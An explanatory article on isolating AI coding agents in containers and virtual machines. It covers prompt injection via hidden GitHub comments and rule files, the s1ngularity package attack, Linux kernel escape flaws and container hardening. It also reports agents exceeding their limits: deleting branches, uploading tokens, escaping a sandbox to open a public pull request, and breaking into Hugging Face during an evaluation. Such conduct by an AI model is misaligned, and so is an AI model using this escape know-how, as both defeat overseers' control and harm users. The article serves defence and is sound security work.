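# Running untrusted AI coding agents in virtual machines or containers: kernel flaws, root access and data theft

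## What a coding agent does and what a sandbox has to protect

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a software project. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model reads files, runs commands, checks the output and edits code, repeating these steps until it judges the task done. Two popular examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Unlike older coding assistants, which only suggested the next line, an agent has a shell and can run any command that the developer could run. Unless something restricts it, it runs these commands on the developer's own machine, with access to the developer's files, passwords and logged-in sessions.

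A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Developers usually build one from a container or a virtual machine. The host is the underlying machine and its operating system.

### An ordinary task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an open-source project. The agent has to clone the repository (copy its files from a site such as GitHub), install its dependencies, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal that the maintainers accept the change.

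Cloning a project runs none of its code, but it exposes the agent to the project's text. The agent reads the README, the comments in the source, the bug report and often a rule file, which contains the project's standing instructions for agents. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found that all eight accepted rule files from the project folder. Seven added the contents to the model's instructions without notifying the user. Anyone with a GitHub account can write a bug report, and the agent may receive more of it than a person sees, because GitHub does not display HTML comments but keeps them in the raw text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a report from July 2026 in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. The visible text is a complaint about special characters, but a hidden comment contains instructions for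 the project's own issue-sorting agent to copy an access token, a string that works like a password, to a place from which later steps could leak it.

Strangers' code first runs when a project's packages are installed. Any sizeable project depends on packages that depend on other packages. npm, the main registry and installer for JavaScript, lets each package run its own script during installation, and hardly anyone reads those scripts beforehand.

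Running the tests then executes the project's code and everything it imports. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a data-stealing script in 20 real repositories and ran Codex on them 1,920 times with the model GPT-5.4. They counted a theft whenever a planted secret reached a dummy server. The script stole the secret in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% when the task was to install and build the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low rates for features and bug fixes to the closer reading that changing code requires. An agent told to run the tests has little reason to inspect them first. Written security rules made the agent warn the user more often but did not reliably reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run. Theft rates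 varied with the agent and the model, but running the tests was the riskiest task in all four combinations tested.

To open the pull request, the agent needs a network connection and a credential that lets it act as the user on GitHub. Reviewers' replies then give it more outside text to read. The project may also use its own agent to review the contribution. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found in *GitInject* that automated reviewers can load configuration files from an unaccepted contribution and treat them as instructions from their operator. In one afternoon of routine work, the developer's agent has therefore handled text and code from strangers while holding a working credential and internet access.

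### Where the harm comes from

Coding agents can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes cases of agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and attempting changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to an overeager model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models, told to post its results only to Slack, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could open a public pull request.

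One safeguard is to have a person approve each command, but people who have to click "OK" every few steps soon stop reading. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this confirmation fatigue. On most of its plans, Anthropic now uses a classifier instead of a person by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier checks each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Willison thinks this is better than constant approvals, but he worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

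In a prompt injection, text that an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives the developer's request and the contents of a stranger's file in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker's commands then run with the developer's privileges, which explains the title of *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026). Lee and colleagues got five of their eight agents to run arbitrary commands, and four to send out data from anywhere on the machine, without the user doing or approving anything.

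Attacks of this kind appear to be rare in the wild. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 43 attacks, roughly one in 3.3 million items. More than half were aimed at the maintainers' own agents, so the targets were not random. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the hidden comments were removed. The search covered only text that GitHub hides from human readers, so it would have missed instructions written in plain sight or placed on a web page that the agent fetches.

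A malicious dependency can do harm without manipulating the model. On 26 August 2025, in an attack known as "s1ngularity", attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects with around six million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account by Strumpflohner, traces the compromise to a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows. The workflow ran text from the titles of incoming pull requests as commands. The attackers used this flaw to obtain a GitHub token, which they then used to steal the token for publishing Nx to npm. The malicious versions stayed online for four hours. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the case as CVE-2025-10894 and rates its severity 9.6 out of 10.

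Each malicious version ran a script right after installation. The script collected environment variables, GitHub and npm tokens and other credentials, then posted them in a public repository that it created under the victim's GitHub account. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked. GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for exposed credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half the secrets were still valid when it checked. In a second wave, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767, so the total is known only roughly.

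The feature of the script that drew the most press attention was its use of AI agents already on the machine. It looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started whichever it found with approval prompts switched off, and asked for a list of files worth stealing. This worked badly. Wiz found that it led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, partly because the agents were missing or misconfigured and partly because Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. GitGuardian found the list on only 95 of 366 targeted systems. The ordinary script did most of the damage. Docker, which has a commercial interest because it sells sandboxes, points out that the script on the victim's machine used no exploit and did not break out of any isolation, since it ran with the developer's own access to files.

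### What separates a container from a virtual machine

A sandbox would have changed what that script found, but how reliably it restricts a program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory, files, devices and the network, and the processor gives it powers that ordinary programs lack. To open a file or contact another machine, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. Linux has several hundred kinds of system call, and the code that handles them is the kernel's attack surface, meaning code that an attacker can reach and whose flaws they might exploit. Root is the administrator's account, which is exempt from most of the kernel's permission checks.

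A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel treats specially. Tools such as Docker create one by switching on several separate Linux mechanisms together, and Linux itself has no object called a container.

- **Namespaces** give the processes their own view of the machine: their own file tree, list of processes and network interfaces. A file outside that view has no path by which code in the container could open it.
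- **Control groups**, or cgroups, cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that the container may use. They keep runaway code from starving the host, but they hide nothing.
- **Capabilities** are the pieces into which Linux divides root's power, about forty in all. One permits changes to network settings and another permits loading code into the kernel. A process can be root in name and hold only a few of them.
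- **Seccomp filters** are rules that the kernel applies to each system call a process makes. If a filter refuses a call, the code behind that call is out of the attacker's reach, faults included.

Root in a container is therefore less powerful than root on the host. In Docker's usual configuration, it has the same user ID as the host's root, but it sees less of the system and has fewer capabilities. A user namespace can also map it to an unprivileged account on the host. Either way, the host's kernel enforces all the restrictions and also handles the container's system calls. One serious kernel flaw can undo every restriction at once, and Linux has a long record of such flaws.

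A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that boots its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Programs in the VM make their system calls to this kernel. Software called the hypervisor uses processor features to run the guest while keeping it out of the host's memory. The virtual machine monitor (VMM), a program on the host, supplies the guest with simulated disks, network cards and other devices. Root in a VM, or guest root, has full control of the guest and can load code into the guest kernel, replace it or crash it, but this gives it no authority over the host. To get out, an attacker has to find a fault in the hypervisor, the VMM or another service that the host offers to the guest.

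*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a macOS sandbox that runs the agent in a microVM, a VM that starts quickly and has few simulated devices. On Linux, a VM's guest can reach much less of the host's kernel than a container can, but it can still reach some of it, because the usual hypervisor, KVM, is part of that kernel. Prasakis's claim that the host's kernel is not reachable with a microVM is therefore slightly too strong as a general statement. The more careful statement in Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely is that a flaw in the guest kernel does not directly compromise the host, but a VM's security still depends heavily on the hypervisor and the code that simulates devices.

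### The threat model and its two boundaries

Prasakis's threat model assumes that the agent itself is the attacker and has full privileges inside the sandbox, whether an injected instruction turned it hostile or it went wrong on its own. It also covers a poisoned package that gains root. The assumption is reasonable because agents often need root to install system software, and the s1ngularity script shows that an attack may come with little warning. An attacker with root can switch off a firewall rule or delete a log inside the sandbox, so a control is reliable only if it sits where that attacker cannot change it.

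Prasakis then draws two boundaries. The south boundary, between the sandbox and the host, protects the host's running system and every file that the user has not shared with the sandbox. The north boundary is between the sandbox and all other machines, on the internet or the local network. Traffic leaving across it is called egress. Controls there have to prevent exfiltration, which is sending data to someone who should not have it, and keep a hostile agent from using the sandbox to attack others. Prasakis's example of a northern failure is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, chained several vulnerabilities to reach the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

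Whether an attacker can reach the host and whether data can leave are separate questions. If the malicious Nx package runs in a VM that holds only the project folder and has an open internet connection, the developer's SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets stay out of reach on the host, so the south boundary has held. But if the agent has a GitHub token for its pull request, the script can take the token and the private source code and publish both. A stronger hypervisor would not prevent that theft. Network controls enforced by the host do depend on the south boundary, though, because an attacker who breaks through to the host can usually remove them. SideKernel keeps the agent's own login in a proxy outside the VM. The agent can still write to the project folder, and Prasakis accepts that it may read, change or destroy anything there.

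### How many developers use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 (51.5%) had never done so. Among the 35, who could give several reasons, 21 said they had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, 9 did not think the benefit was worth the effort and 7 thought their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Not all of the 35 were therefore running their agents unconfined.

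Prasakis calls the survey informal and treats its results as signals. He recruited through his professional network, a Zurich start-up community and forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He expects real adoption to be well below 38.2%, which seems right given this sample.

The 33 current and former sandbox users complained mostly about convenience. Eight had to recreate their tools, settings and logins, eight had trouble with ports and networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four mentioned speed, and nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. The networking and file-sharing problems are hard to eliminate because the usual fix for each is to open one of the two boundaries slightly.

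## Linux kernel flaws that let code out of containers

The host kernel confines a container using namespaces, capabilities and seccomp filters. It keeps the records for these mechanisms in its memory, such as which file tree a process sees and which capabilities it holds, and checks them when the process makes a request. An attacker who can change kernel memory can therefore change these records and make their process root on the host, with access to the host's file tree, without having to bypass each mechanism separately. Every other container on the machine loses its protection at the same time, because the same kernel keeps its records.

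shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a programmer's guide to the options, describes namespaces as "visibility walls" and denies that they are security boundaries. Seccomp filters do more, but they leave most of the kernel's entry points open. By the guide's count, Linux has roughly 340 system calls and Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of them, which leaves about 300. Once the filter has allowed a call, it cannot protect against a fault in the code behind it, and it has to allow most of what a coding agent needs, including reading files, opening sockets and starting processes.

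Some container escapes have other causes, such as faults in runc, the program that starts containers. On a Mac, Docker runs all its containers inside one Linux VM, so the kernel at risk is the VM's rather than the Mac's own.

### How user namespaces widen the attack surface

User namespaces let ordinary users reach much more of the kernel than they once could. Writing firewall rules, mounting filesystems and shaping network traffic all require capabilities that only root used to have. On systems that permit it, any user can now create a user namespace, and inside it that user is root and holds every capability.

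Those capabilities apply only to things that belong to the namespace, such as a private network with no connections. But the kernel uses the same code to configure private networks and the real one, and a memory fault in that code corrupts the kernel that everybody shares. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-71066* (2026) records a typical case, a fault in the code that schedules network packets. According to its analysis, an attacker can trigger the fault only if they can create a new user and network namespace.

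Docker's default seccomp filter stops a container from creating namespaces unless it has been given extra capabilities. An agent in a default Docker container may therefore reach less kernel code than an ordinary user logged in to the host. Kubernetes, the usual system for running containers across many machines, applies no seccomp filter unless its operator configures one, and Docker's privileged mode removes both the filter and the limits on capabilities. A Linux distribution can also restrict user namespaces for everyone, as Ubuntu has done since version 24.04, but containers that run without root on the host and many lightweight sandboxes depend on them.

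### The record from 2016 to 2026

The table lists ten well-known security flaws. A CVE number is a public identifier for one. The last column refers to Docker's standard settings on Linux at the time.

| Year and flaw | Faulty part of the kernel | Years undetected | What the attacker needed | Did default settings block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) | Memory management | 9 | Any local account | No |
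| 2017, CVE-2017-7308 | Packet sockets | Nearly 6 | The raw-network capability | No, Docker grants it |
| 2017, CVE-2017-16995 | eBPF program checker | Over 1 | Permission to load eBPF programs | Yes |
| 2022, CVE-2022-0185 | Filesystem context | Nearly 3 | Administrator's capability in any user namespace | Yes |
| 2022, CVE-2022-0492 | Control groups | About 14 | Ability to mount control groups, for example from a new user namespace | Yes |
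| 2022, Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) | Pipes | Under 2 | Any local account | No |
| 2024, CVE-2024-1086 | nf_tables firewall | About 10 | Network administration in any user namespace | Yes |
| 2026, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Cryptography interface | Nearly 9 | Any local account | No, until Docker Engine 29.4.3 |
| 2026, Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500) | IPsec and RxRPC networking | 9 and 3 | A local account | Unclear |
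| 2026, CVE-2026-46331 | Traffic control | Unclear | Capability to configure traffic control | Probably |

Dirty COW was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap at the wrong moment. When a program tries to change a page of memory that it shares with other programs, Linux is supposed to give the program its own copy. With the right timing, an attacker could write to the original instead, changing a file they were only allowed to read. According to *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), the exploit often took several attempts and sometimes crashed the machine. Dirty Pipe, which Max Kellermann found while investigating corrupted log files, had much the same effect without the race. A leftover flag made the kernel treat a file's cached contents as a buffer that a program could write to.

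Docker's defaults block access to only one of the two flaws from 2017. The first was in packet sockets, which let a program send and receive raw network frames. A faulty size check allowed an attacker to overwrite kernel memory. Using packet sockets requires the raw-network capability, which Docker gives containers by default so that tools such as `ping` work. The second flaw was in eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel after a checker tests whether they are safe. The checker mishandled certain numbers and accepted programs that could read and write kernel memory, but Docker's default filter blocks the system call that loads such programs.

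CVE-2022-0185 came from an arithmetic error in the handling of mount options, and its finders used it to break out of a container in Google's exploit bounty programme. CVE-2024-1086 was a flaw in the firewall code that made the kernel release the same memory twice. User namespaces let ordinary users exploit both flaws. CVE-2022-0492 was a missing permission check, not memory corruption. An old feature of control groups makes the kernel run a chosen program as the host's root, and the kernel failed to check that whoever chose the program was really an administrator. Any one of seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux would have stopped it. AppArmor and SELinux are Linux security modules, which check operations inside the kernel against a policy.

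Docker's defaults therefore stopped four of the ten attacks, and probably one more. Each of these needed an administrative function that a filter can block without disrupting most programs. The others relied on ordinary operations or on a capability that Docker grants by default. The list can't be used to estimate a success rate, since these flaws are famous because someone built a working exploit. It does suggest that a well-configured container blocks a good share of kernel attacks but can't stop the rest until someone patches the host.

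### Copy Fail

When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy of the contents in memory, in the page cache, so that later reads don't have to wait for the disk. All processes on the machine share this cache. Normally a process can change a file's cached contents only if it has permission to write to the file. The Copy Fail flaw let any user who could open a certain kind of socket write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they could read.

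Four bytes were enough because an attacker could repeat the write. Some programs, such as the one for switching users, run as root no matter who starts them, and an attacker who altered one of these in memory could become root by running it. The kernel never marked the altered cached pages as changed, so it never saved them to disk, and tools that compare files on disk with known checksums did not detect the change. Im's team ran the same 732-byte script on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16, and got root on all four.

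Three kernel changes over six years combined to produce the flaw. In 2011 developers added a routine for encrypted network traffic that used its output buffer as scratch space, which was harmless at the time. In 2015 they opened this family of routines to ordinary programs through a socket type called AF_ALG, and a program could pass in a file's cached pages without copying them. In 2017 an optimisation made input and output share the same memory, so the scratch data could land in the cached file. Im considers each change reasonable on its own. The fix removed the 2017 optimisation, which had brought no real benefit.

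An AI tool helped find Copy Fail. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, had studied AF_ALG for Google's bounty and suspected that cached file pages might end up where they should not. He described this in a short prompt to Xint Code, the company's analysis tool, and had it examine the kernel's cryptography code. About an hour later it returned a report with Copy Fail as the most severe finding. Theori promotes the tool, so its account of what Lee and the tool each contributed deserves some caution, but even in that account the decisive hint came from a person who already knew the code. Im adds that the scan found other serious flaws, including another way to gain root access.

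### Why a shared image layer carries the damage

A container image is a stack of read-only layers, and Docker stores each layer only once on the host. Ten containers built on the same Debian base all read the same file when they run a common program, so they also share its cached pages. If one container changes that file in the normal way, the storage system first makes a private copy for it, and the other nine still read the original. Copy Fail skipped that step by writing directly to the cached page. The next container to run the program would run the altered version, even if the two containers shared no folder or network.

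Docker (2026) confirms that altered pages are visible to the host and to every container that uses the same file, and that the attack needed no privileges beyond those of a default container.

The attacker could alter only files they could read, so they could not directly target host files that were not visible from the container. To reach the host, they needed something shared, such as a layer from which a more privileged container also ran a program, or a folder that the host also used. Mounting that folder read-only would not have helped, because the faulty write bypassed the usual permission check. The severity of Copy Fail therefore depended on what the container shared. A single agent in a container that shared little had fewer ways out than one on a busy server with many tenants, though it could still become root inside its container.

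Early warnings reflected this uncertainty. Ubuntu's advisory, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026), said that the flaw "may facilitate container escape scenarios" but that nobody had yet published an exploit that did this. Theori announced a second article on escaping from Kubernetes. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) warned that a malicious automated build job could gain root access on the machine that runs it, a situation close to that of a coding agent.

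### How long hosts stayed exposed

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) has the most complete timeline. Two later Ubuntu notices, *Linux kernel (Azure FIPS) vulnerabilities* (Zaiden, 2026) and *USN-8499-1* (2026), extend the timeline to specialised kernels. The dates for 6 May come from REinject, a personal blog.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from public exploit |
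|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel's security team | −37 |
| 1 April | Developers commit the fix to the main kernel | −28 |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a CVE number; Red Hat rates it Moderate | −7 |
| 29 April | Theori publishes its account and a working exploit | 0 |
| 1 May | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 2 |
| 4 May | Red Hat releases its first fix, for RHEL 9 | 5 |
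| 6 May | Red Hat fixes RHEL 8; Docker releases Engine 29.4.3 | 7 |
| 4 June | Ubuntu fixes its Azure FIPS kernel | 36 |
| 2 July | Ubuntu fixes its Xilinx kernel | 64 |

An RHEL 9 host thus went at least five days without a vendor fix while a working exploit was public. For the last three of those days, CISA had already confirmed real attacks. Debian and AlmaLinux were a little quicker. *Copy Fail Linux Kernel Vulnerability Now Patched in Debian, Ubuntu, and Others* (Nestor, 2026) reported fixes for both on 3 May.

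Ubuntu's fix is harder to date. On the day of disclosure, Ubuntu distributed an update that blocked the faulty module, and it released repaired kernels later. Nestor counted Ubuntu among the patched distributions on 3 May, possibly because of the module block, but Docker's article of 27 May still described Ubuntu's kernel fix as missing. The block should also have protected most machines with the two specialised kernels, so the 36- and 64-day waits for repaired kernels overstate the exposure of anyone who installed the earlier update. Red Hat builds the module into its kernel, so its customers could not block it in the same way and had to change the boot settings instead.

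All these figures are minimums. Ubuntu installs security updates automatically every 24 hours, but a new kernel takes effect only after a reboot, and a developer's workstation can easily run for weeks without one. The four weeks before disclosure were also a risk, because the fix was already in the public source code and anyone who understood it could have worked out the flaw from it.

The University of Toronto's *Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) relayed reports of attacks on 30 April, one day after Copy Fail was disclosed, and said 91 versions of the exploit were circulating. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) called the flaw actively exploited on 4 May. According to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026), Microsoft had at that point seen only preliminary testing, and US federal agencies had until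 15 May to patch. None of these notices describes a real attack that used Copy Fail to escape a container, so the evidence for escapes comes from how the page cache works and from researchers' demonstrations.

### Docker's stopgap

In Engine 29.4.2, Docker tried to keep containers away from the faulty kernel code by blocking AF_ALG sockets in the default seccomp filter. Programs could still open these sockets through an older Linux system call that bundles several socket operations and passes their details by pointer. A seccomp filter can read a system call's number and plain arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer to data elsewhere in memory, so it cannot tell whether the older call is opening an AF_ALG socket or another kind.

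Docker therefore blocked the older call entirely, which broke networking in many 32-bit programs, including some games and anything built with the Go language for 32-bit Intel processors. Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* had already withdrawn an earlier attempt to block rarely used socket types for the same reason.

Engine 29.4.3 restored the older call and moved the block to AppArmor and SELinux, which check the request when the kernel creates the socket and so catch it whichever call the program used. AppArmor protects Docker by default on Ubuntu and Debian. On systems that use SELinux, such as Fedora and RHEL, the administrator has to turn on Docker's SELinux support, which is off by default according to Moby's release notes, *docker-v29.4.3*. A Fedora user who upgraded Docker but changed nothing else remained exposed to the flaw until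 the kernel update arrived.

### Five more page-cache flaws in eight weeks

Between 29 April and 25 June 2026, researchers and kernel developers disclosed six flaws, including Copy Fail, that could let data be written to the cached copy of a file. To save time, the kernel's networking code passes file contents by reference, so any later step that edits a packet in place must first make a private copy. All six flaws arose because some code failed to make that copy.

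Dirty Frag combined two of these flaws. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) locates one in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other in RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed filesystem. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported both privately at the end of April. According to the timeline in the blog post *Dirty Frag* (2026), he and the Linux distributions agreed on 7 May to keep the details secret for five days, but a third party published the IPsec flaw the same day, and Kim then released everything. University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability “Dirty Flag”* (2026) notes that an exploit was public before any official patch, and on 8 May the RxRPC flaw still had no fix, even in the main kernel.

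Blocking the Copy Fail module did not protect against Dirty Frag, which used different code. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Ubuntu's warning that the flaw might also help an attacker escape a container. It is unclear from the advisories whether Docker's default settings prevented this. University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) advised users to disable three modules, and on 13 May it told them to keep these disabled even on patched kernels because of a variant called Fragnesia. The kernel uses a marker to recognise memory that belongs to a file. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) explains that one function lost this marker when it merged packets, so the check before decryption no longer worked.

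CVE-2026-46331, made public on 16 June, is a flaw in a traffic-control feature that rewrites parts of passing packets. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46331* (2026), the code calculated which part of a packet to copy before it knew the final position of the edit, so the edit could fall outside the copied part. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that an exploit is public and advises administrators to check whether untrusted users can obtain the capabilities it requires. A default Docker container does not have them and cannot create a user namespace to get them. Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the filter for Ethernet bridges, which an attacker can reach only by configuring the filter's rules.

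Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reported on 26 October that six more flaws had become public, and that one of them had a working root exploit but no merged fix. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* links that flaw to the kernel's fix for Dirty Frag. The company TuxCare used the exploit to get root access on current versions of AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu, including Ubuntu 26.04, which Copy Fail had not affected.

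The same month, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) described a flaw in the kernel's TCP code, which handles most internet traffic. Anthropic said it had used the flaw to run commands as root on servers with MPTCP, an extension that spreads one connection over several network paths. Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fixes when the article appeared.

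The year's record is weak evidence that AI tools will make kernel flaws surface faster from now on. AI tools were involved in both Copy Fail and the TCP flaw, and the record fits a faster pace, but it covers a single year in which many researchers searched the same area for variants of one famous flaw.

### What CVE totals and line counts measure

The Linux kernel now receives several thousand CVEs a year, a number often cited in comparisons of containers with virtual machines. The count mostly reflects the kernel project's policy for assigning CVEs. Since February 2024 the project has issued its own CVE numbers, and it assigns one to nearly every fix that might conceivably affect security, usually without determining whether anyone could exploit the flaw.

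Ubuntu's *USN-8278-1* update notice lists nearly 200 CVE numbers and describes only one of them individually, Copy Fail. The other affected parts include drivers for a Sound Blaster sound card, industrial sensors and Texas Instruments audio devices. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026060354* (2026) rated 80% of the 205 flaws in a SUSE update as low severity and only 2%, about four flaws, as high.

The totals are so large because they include bugs that are of no use to an attacker in an ordinary container, each of which counts as much as Copy Fail. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-68327* (2025) describes a crash in the driver for a Renesas USB controller, which happens when an administrator disconnects the driver after a certain setup. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-46279* describes a label missing from some memory pages early in boot, which set off a warning in a debugging tool.

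CVSS severity scores don't reliably show how exposed a container is to a flaw. Copy Fail, Fragnesia and CVE-2026-46331 all score 7.8 out of 10, but a default Docker container was vulnerable to Copy Fail and probably not to CVE-2026-46331. The bridge-filter flaw scores 8.8 even though exploiting it requires special rights.

The score for Copy Fail also came with a misleading explanation. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces the reasoning that the kernel developer Sasha Levin recorded on 25 April. Levin discussed encryption keys and crashes, did not mention the page cache, and concluded that the flaw "does not cross a VM, IOMMU, or separate sandbox boundary", which was wrong for containers. James points out that Theori had given the kernel's security team a working exploit, and that a public message had mentioned the page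 cache as early as 27 March. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied on the list that the CVE team did not know an exploit was imminent. This helps explain Red Hat's first rating of Moderate, since the people who rated the flaw did not have the evidence that its finders had supplied.

A container's exposure to kernel flaws depends on the kernel code that a process inside it can trigger, including modules that the kernel loads on request. Total lines of code are therefore another poor measure. The shayon.dev guide puts the kernel at about 40 million lines, but much of that is for other types of processor or is drivers for hardware that a given machine does not have.

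The number of system calls a container is allowed to make is a poor measure of how much kernel code it can reach. Opening a socket is a single system call, which Docker has to allow, but it gives access to dozens of network protocols and other interfaces, including AF_ALG. Before Copy Fail, Docker's filter blocked one rarely used type of socket but left AF_ALG open to every container, even though few programs use it.

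### What Google's exploit bounty shows

Working exploits are better evidence than CVE totals, and for several years Google has paid researchers who break into a kernel it set up for the purpose. In June 2023, Google reviewed 42 submissions and found that 60% had used io_uring, an interface added to Linux in 2019 that lets programs queue many file and network operations at once. By then Google had paid around a million dollars for io_uring flaws. It disabled the interface in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and blocked ordinary Android apps from using it.

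Docker similarly blocked io_uring in the default seccomp filter of Engine 25.0.4, according to a 2024 user complaint, *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*. Docker Desktop 4.42.0 went further, blocking io_uring even with the seccomp filter switched off, according to Krasikov, a user on Docker's forum.

The bounty results are biased because researchers look where they expect to be paid, and a new interface with a few known flaws attracts more of them. The 60% figure therefore describes where exploits came from in those years and can't be used to predict where the next one will appear. It does show that most successful attacks can come through one optional feature that most containers don't need. Most containers don't need AF_ALG either. Lee had already mapped it during his work for the bounty, but Docker's default settings left it open until the exploit for Copy Fail was public.

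## Configuring a container for an agent, and how often models escape one

Docker's default settings have to suit almost any program, so an operator who knows what a container is for can tighten them considerably. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a full example of a hardened container, and several of the steps below come from it. Some steps block particular attacks, while others only limit the damage afterwards, and several also interfere with ordinary development work.

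### Hardening steps in order

The first step is to run the agent as an ordinary user. Docker starts a container's processes as root unless the image or the command specifies another user. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* says that running as an unprivileged user is the best way to prevent privilege escalation from inside a container. The `--user` option sets the user, and an unprivileged user can't write to most of the kernel's control files, which several escapes require. This option is best combined with `no-new-privileges`, which stops programs such as `sudo` from giving root's powers to whoever starts them. The agent can then no longer install system packages, so the developer has to put compilers and database clients into the image beforehand and rebuild it whenever the agent needs something else. Packages that install into the user's own folders, as most npm packages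 do, still work.

If something in the container has to run as root, it's safer to map that root to an ordinary user on the host, using Docker's `userns-remap` setting. In Docker's example, root inside the container is user number 231072 on the host, which belongs to no real account and has no privileges there. The mapping relies on a user namespace that Docker creates before any of the container's code runs, with only the capabilities that the operator chose. If the agent's code created its own user namespace, it would have every capability inside it.

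The mapping applies to the whole Docker installation and hides existing images, so Docker advises turning it on in a new installation. A mounted project folder belongs to the wrong user until someone changes its ownership. The Docker daemon, the background service that manages containers, still runs as root unless the operator switches to Docker's rootless mode. Docker Desktop does not support the mapping.

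The next step is to drop every capability with `--cap-drop ALL`. Otherwise, Docker gives root in the container a default set, including `CAP_NET_RAW`, which was required to exploit one of the 2017 kernel flaws. Dropping all capabilities can break `ping`, and it breaks package installation as root because package managers change file ownership. The operator can restore individual capabilities, but some are enough for an escape on their own, including `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and `CAP_SYS_MODULE`, which allows loading kernel modules.

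The seccomp filter should stay on. Docker describes its default filter as "moderately protective". It is an allowlist, so it also blocks any system call that Docker has not yet considered. A custom filter can block more, but it works best for a program whose behaviour the operator knows in advance, and an agent may run any compiler, debugger or test suite. The more common mistake is to switch the filter off. A browser for testing web pages often fails inside a container because its own sandbox needs namespaces that the filter blocks, and disabling the filter is an easy way to remove the error.

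A read-only root filesystem (`--read-only`) keeps an attacker from altering the container's programs or leaving something behind for the next session, but it does not prevent an escape. The agent still needs somewhere to write, so Anthropic's example adds two temporary folders held in memory, 100 MB for temporary files and 500 MB for the home directory. Programs cannot be run from either folder. A JavaScript project's dependencies can fill that space, and many build tools compile a small program into a temporary folder and run it from there, which this setup blocks. The example also mounts the source code read-only, which suits an agent that reviews code but not one that must fix bugs. For agents that write, Anthropic suggests an overlay, a separate layer that collects the changes so that a person can inspect, apply or discard them.

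Privileged mode is never safe for a container running an untrusted agent. It removes the seccomp filter and the limits on capabilities, and it gives the container access to the host's devices, including its disks.

An agent's container should never have the Docker socket mounted either. Programs use this file to send commands to the Docker daemon, which normally runs as root and can start a container with any settings. Anyone who can use the socket therefore effectively has root on the host, even from a container with no capabilities. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because programs can still send commands through it.

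The last step is to patch the host and reboot it. Docker Desktop's own VM gets new kernels through updates to the application.

### Building and running containers from inside one

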